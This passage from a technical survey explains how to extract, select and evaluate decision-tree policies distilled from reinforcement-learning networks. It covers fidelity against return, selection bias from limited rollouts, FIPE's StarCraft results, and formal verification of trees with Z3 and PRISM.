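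dtPaynt, a method by Andriushchenko and colleagues, first finds the best policy with no size limit and uses a logic solver to check whether a tree of the permitted depth can represent it. If not, it divides the possible trees into smaller sets and repeats the process on each, skipping any set whose best policy is no better than the best tree found so far. It can also shrink an existing tree. On a model with 1.5 million states, it cut one from 236 internal nodes to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. But in tests by Kinská and colleagues, it solved only 15 of 38 problems within 20 minutes.

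Training a tree on the reward can also work with only a simulator. CUSTARD gives the agent extra actions that each test one feature and carry a small reward penalty. The agent must choose its real action using only the test results, so its behaviour always corresponds to a tree. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) adjusts the tests of an axis-aligned tree with the same kind of policy-gradient updates used to train neural networks.

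These methods avoid the mismatch with a teacher, but their training can get stuck. In the DiPRL comparison, one directly trained tree scored 0 on DoorKey and failed completely on mountain car. An earlier method for training programs scored 0.63 on DoorKey with a blend of many possible programs, but 0.32 once the blend was reduced to a single program.

### Why imitation remains useful

Exact search needs a list of states and the probabilities of moving between them. Dividing each of the seven features of Atari Pong into 20 intervals would give 1.28 billion states, and Bastani and colleagues had no model of the game's dynamics to supply the probabilities. VIPER needed only the simulator and a trained network, and it found a tree with a perfect score. Vos and Verwer acknowledge this advantage and leave closing the gap between the two approaches to future work.

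The mismatch also matters less when the tree is meant to describe the network. A policy that always stays in lane 1 is a good replacement for a network that weaves, but it doesn't show how the network drives. The useful remedies for a poor description are a larger tree or a tree that covers only part of the task, such as one stretch of the road.

When the tree will replace the teacher, two simple checks can reveal a mismatch without a model. The first is to run every constant policy, which would immediately find the safe lane in PotholeWorld. The second is to count how often the tree's own rollouts reach each leaf. If the tree performs badly and several of its leaves go unused, it is probably using its limited size to represent the teacher's route, as in frozen lake. It then makes sense to train a tree of the same size directly on the reward, and the extracted tree can serve as the starting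 point.

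## Choosing the final tree and testing it

VIPER fits a tree in every round, so 80 rounds leave 80 trees to choose from. In Bastani and colleagues' pseudocode, VIPER returns the best tree "on cross validation", which usually means testing each model on data held out from its training. As the worked example showed, that test can favour the wrong tree. Trees meant to replace the teacher should therefore be compared by their return in new rollouts, and trees meant to describe it by their fidelity on the states the teacher visits.

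### Why the best score is too high

Suppose ten trees are equally good, each with a true average return of 200. The returns of single rollouts have a standard deviation of 100, about the same as for Ringer and Tokic's tree on lunar lander with continuous actions. If each tree gets ten rollouts, its average has a standard error of 100/√10 = 31.6. The highest of the ten averages is expected to be 1.54 standard errors above 200, or about 249, even though that tree is no better than the others.

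| Rollouts per tree | Standard error | Expected best score, 10 trees | Expected best score, 80 trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 31.6 | 249 | 277 |
| 50 | 14.1 | 222 | 234 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 215 | 224 |

In practice some trees are better than others, and then selection does help. Let τ be the standard deviation of the trees' true returns and σ the standard error of each score. If both are roughly normal, the best of ten trees has

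expected score = average + 1.54 √(τ² + σ²)

expected true return = average + 1.54 τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

With τ = 20 and ten rollouts per tree, the winner scores 258, but its true return is about 216. With 100 rollouts per tree, the winner scores 234 and its true return is about 228. The extra rollouts select a better tree and bring its score closer to its true return.

The remedy is to run the selected tree again in rollouts that weren't used to select it, and to report only those results. When Vasić and colleagues did this for MoËT, the score of their best lunar lander mixture dropped from 261.9 to 248.0.

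Testing every tree thoroughly is wasteful. One could give each of 80 trees 20 rollouts, give the best five another 200 each, and then run the winner 300 more times for the final figure. That is 2,900 rollouts, none of which needs the teacher. The final test needs new random seeds, but within each earlier stage all trees should share the same seeds, so that none wins because its starting states were easier. Garrido-Merchán used the same 300 seeded rollouts for the teacher and all its students on his control tasks.

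### One good tree or a reliable method

Fresh rollouts measure how well one tree performs, but not whether a second extraction would work as well, since the extraction's rollouts and resampling and the teacher's training all involve chance. Testing that requires repeating the whole extraction with different seeds, preferably from separately trained teachers.

Five repetitions are often too few to compare two methods. Even if one method wins all five times, the exact signed-rank test that Garrido-Merchán used gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With fifteen teachers, the smallest possible p-value is 0.00006. On his key-and-door task, the benefit of editing the extracted programs was statistically clear with fifteen teachers but not with ten.

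He summarises the fifteen results by their interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. This keeps one extreme result from dominating the comparison, but three complete failures in fifteen extractions would not affect the mean. Anyone who plans to extract a tree once and use it should want to know about those failures, so the report should also include the worst result.

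Rollouts of a single tree can also vary, and the average return doesn't show how much. A cart-pole tree with an average return of 250 out of 500 might drop the pole halfway through every rollout, or it might balance the pole to the end in half of them and drop it at once in the others. In the second case, the tree may just need a fix for certain starting states.

### What each measure shows and hides

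| Measure | What it shows | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return | Whether the tree can do the task | How it does it, rare failures, and anything the reward leaves out |
| Fidelity on the teacher's states | How well the tree describes the network's normal behaviour | What happens after the tree makes a mistake |
| Fidelity on the student's states | Whether the tree copies the teacher's corrections in the places it actually reaches | How well it describes the network in normal use |
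| Cost of disagreements | How much return the tree's different choices lose | Harmless differences, and errors in the Q-values |
| Distance between state distributions | Whether the tree and the network take similar routes | Which actions they choose along the way |
| Size | Roughly how much there is to read or verify | How hard each test is to understand |

Returns are hard to compare across tasks without a common scale. *ORCAID* divides the student's return by the teacher's, with a ratio close to 1 as the goal. This ratio can mislead when returns are negative. On Acrobot, Ringer and Tokic's tree had a return of −86 and its teacher −84, which gives a ratio of 1.02 although the tree did slightly worse. Kohler and colleagues avoid this problem by using a scale that runs from a random agent's return to the teacher's.

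Fidelity is hard to interpret without a baseline. If a driving network brakes in 5% of states, a tree that never brakes has a fidelity of 95%. Computing fidelity separately for each of the teacher's actions reveals the problem, because the tree's fidelity for braking is zero.

Measured agreement also depends on whether the teacher samples its actions or always takes the most probable one. If a teacher samples and takes its most probable action 60% of the time, even a tree that always picks that action will agree with it in only 60% of states. Garrido-Merchán avoids this by always comparing the student with the teacher's most probable action. He still calculates two disagreement rates, one on the states that the sampling teacher visits and one on those that its deterministic version visits.

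Exact agreement is too strict a measure for continuous actions. Al-Tamari and Kadour compare their tree's torque with the network's by mean squared error and by R², the share of the variation in the network's torque that the tree reproduces. Their tree can output only a few fixed torques, so some error would remain even if its output were always the available torque nearest to the network's.

### High fidelity with a poor return, and the reverse

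On cart-pole, Garrido-Merchán extracted a list of nine rules that chose the teacher's action in about 90% of held-out states, but its return was only about 210, against 490 for the teacher. A list of about 34 rules reached 473. On lunar lander, lists that he fitted once to the teacher's data agreed with the teacher more often as he allowed finer thresholds, yet all of them crashed, with returns between −467 and −240, against 221 for the teacher. These students are ordered rule lists, but small trees can suffer from the same compounding errors.

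A tree can also have low fidelity without losing any return. Suppose that in Pong the ball is moving away from the player in half the states, and that the paddle's movements make no difference in those states. The network then picks among its three actions more or less arbitrarily, while the tree always stays still. If the tree copies the network perfectly in the other half, its fidelity is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3, or about 67%, and it loses no return. Actions with identical effects also lower fidelity without reducing return. That may be part of the reason why Qian and Zhao's Road Runner tree, with 18 actions to choose from, matched its teacher in only 54.7% of states.

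A tree can outperform its teacher when some of the actions it chooses differently are better. In the key-and-door task, Garrido-Merchán's extracted programs differed from well-trained teachers in about 5% of states, weighted by how often the teacher visits them. None of those differences did any harm and some helped, so the programs reached the best possible return in all fifteen runs. With undertrained teachers, editing the programs raised the return but also increased the average disagreement rate from 29.2% to 31.5%. Selecting for fidelity would therefore have ruled out some of the edits that fixed the teacher's mistakes.

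The effect of disagreements on return explains such cases better than the number of disagreements does, provided that gains and losses keep their signs. For the unedited programs from undertrained teachers, adding up the effects without their signs gave 0.74, about twice the real difference in return of 0.37, because some disagreements had helped and others had hurt.

Before claiming that a tree outperforms its teacher, one should run the teacher in the same rollouts, both with sampled actions and with its most probable ones. A tree can easily beat a teacher that loses return through random choices, or one whose return is low anyway, like Ringer and Tokic's on lunar lander.

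### Selecting for fidelity

Return is the wrong criterion for a tree meant to describe the network, and some researchers have built fidelity into the extraction itself. In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) argue that methods like VIPER pursue reward and neglect agreement with the network. They are partly right. VIPER does train the tree to agree with the network, but when the tree's size is limited, it gives up agreement first in states with small Q-gaps, and those states may account for most of the network's behavior.

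Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty from the return when it evaluates a tree:

value at a step = return from that step on − η × (teacher's probability of the action − tree's probability of it)²

If the teacher and the tree are both deterministic, the penalty is η at every step where they disagree and zero elsewhere. A larger η puts more emphasis on fidelity.

CART does not use this penalty when building trees. In each round, FIPE builds one tree from the existing data and another using the new rollouts, and keeps the one with the higher penalised value. It also maintains a ranked list of at most ten trees. FIPE adds each new tree at the bottom, runs a small test, and swaps any tree that does better than the one directly above it. If the list exceeds ten, FIPE removes the lowest tree. A tree has to do well in repeated small tests to stay near the top, which reduces the influence of a single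 lucky score, though a good new tree can still be dropped after one unlucky test.

Liu and colleagues tested FIPE on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The table shows two tasks, three marines against three and eight against eight. The figures are averages over ten extractions, with 20 games per extraction. The last two rows replace the tree with a nearest-neighbours classifier, which chooses an action based on the most similar recorded states, and a support vector machine.

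| Student | Fidelity, 3 marines | Wins, 3 marines | Fidelity, 8 marines | Wins, 8 marines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAgger tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

With three marines, FIPE's trees have much higher fidelity than VIPER's and also win more often. With eight marines, every student has a fidelity between 76% and 80%, but win rates range from near zero to 79%. Probably most of that agreement comes from decisions that any student gets right, and the other decisions determine who wins. FIPE's tree wins slightly more often than DAgger's in that task, 24.0% to 22.8%, but the difference is well within the noise for 200 games.

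Liu and colleagues blame VIPER's collapse on its resampling, which discards many records needed for a complicated battle. They compare only the full version of FIPE with the older methods, so the gains could come from the penalty, the ranking or both.

In later work, Dispoto and colleagues say they want the linear policy most similar to the expert, rather than the best one. Their loss adds the squared differences between the two policies' action probabilities to a term for lost reward. *ReShap* (2026), another extraction method, treats the original policy as the ground truth and reports fidelity for each type of student and each training algorithm. Its fidelity formula weights every state in the test set equally, so common states will dominate the score if the set comes from ordinary rollouts.

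Even perfect fidelity means only that the tree's outputs match the network's. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls this external fidelity and distinguishes it from internal fidelity, where the simple model also reaches its decisions in the same way as the original. In Atari Pong, where the ball and the opponent's paddle move together, a tree that tracks the ball could agree almost perfectly with a network that tracks the opponent's paddle. Changing a single input and watching the network's action can reveal such a difference. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this systematically for tasks with discrete features, and without a tree. For a given state, it finds the connected set of nearby states in which the agent acts the same way, and the smallest changes that would alter its action. Comparing those changes with the tree's thresholds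 shows whether the tree's explanation of that decision holds for the network.

### A perfect score and a losing position

Rollouts can miss a policy's failures. In the simplified Pong game of Bastani and colleagues, VIPER's 31-node tree had a perfect score but could still lose. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom. The state has five numbers: the ball's horizontal and vertical positions and velocities, and the paddle's position.

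A tree can complete 50 perfect rollouts and still have a fault. A tree that loses 5.8% of its games has a 5% chance of winning 50 in a row (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Each rollout also stopped after 250 steps, so the test could miss faults that appear later.

The researchers therefore tried to prove that the tree never loses. They only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there, because the same argument then covers every later trip. They assumed a vertical speed of at least 1 unit per step, so a trip down and back takes at most 2 × 20 / 1 = 40 steps. Within each region of the state space, the tree's action and the ball's movement follow linear formulas. The researchers could therefore write the whole 40-step trip as a set of linear inequalities, and they used the solver Z3 to search for a starting state that satisfies them and ends in a miss.

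Z3 found a case near the edge of the screen where the paddle oscillates. The researchers examined it by hand, found a region where the tree's action was clearly bad, and corrected it with an extra test at the top of the tree. Alternatively, they could leave the tree alone and make the paddle one unit longer. After either change, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

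The longer paddle makes the game easier but doesn't fix the bad decision, so the proof would no longer apply with the original paddle. The extra test works without changing the paddle.

The original network did not lose from this position, but Bastani and colleagues cannot know whether it loses from others. One can check whether the network shares a fault by running it from the same state.

### Checking a proved property on the network

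Because a proof about a tree does not cover the network it was extracted from, Farooq and Iqbal tested their neural networks for drones separately. They translated the extracted trees into a model for the PRISM model checker and checked 18 properties, of which 16 held. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, below their limit of 1%. They then simulated the original networks and found that the safety figures differed from those for the trees by less than 0.6 percentage points.

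High fidelity alone could not have justified that conclusion, because one wrong move can cause a collision. With five drones, 200 steps and 97.9% fidelity, a tree and its network disagree about 21 times per run (5 × 200 × 0.021).

The PRISM model partly accounts for these disagreements. At each leaf, the drone takes the leaf's action as often as the network did in the held-out states there (94% on average), and otherwise takes a random alternative. Removing this randomness lowers the collision probability from 0.3% to 0.25%. Real disagreements are less random, because they cluster where several drones are close together. The agreement was also looser for teamwork than for safety, with a gap of 3.7 percentage points in coordinated captures, so each property that matters should be tested separately on the network.

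### Symptoms, causes and checks

When an extraction goes wrong, repeating one step at a time with everything else fixed helps locate the cause. If the same tree gets very different scores in two tests, the tests are too short. If the scores are steady but refitting on the same table changes the return, the cause is the resampling or splits that are nearly tied. If refitting makes no difference but collecting new rollouts does, the table is too small or covers too few situations.

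| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High fidelity on the teacher's states but a poor return | Compounding errors; a few very costly mistakes | Find the first costly disagreement in each failed rollout. Measure fidelity on the tree's own states. Add rounds of relabelling. |
| Return varies widely between extraction seeds | Short tests; small resamples; nearly tied splits; different teachers | Repeat one step at a time. Give CART the weights directly. Compare the teachers' returns. |
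| The tree always chooses the same action | One action has most of the weight; the minimum leaf size blocks a split; a missing feature | Count each action in the table, in the resample and in the teacher's rollouts. Refit without weights, then with a smaller minimum leaf size. |
| A larger tree brings no gain | A missing feature; sampled labels; splits in states where the choice doesn't matter | Look for rows with equal features and different actions. Use the teacher's most probable action. Set a leaf limit instead of a depth limit. |
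| A larger tree helps, but only slowly | Diagonal boundaries; absolute positions where relative ones matter | Add differences between features, or try one oblique split. |
| Full return but low fidelity | Harmless disagreements; actions with the same effect; a different route | Add up the costs of the disagreements. Merge equivalent actions. Compare the states that the tree and the teacher visit. |
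| The chosen tree does worse in new rollouts | Selection by luck | Use more rollouts per tree, then test the winner on new seeds. |
| A solver finds a failure in the tree | An extraction error, or a fault that the network shares | Start the network from the same state. Repair the tree and run the solver again. |
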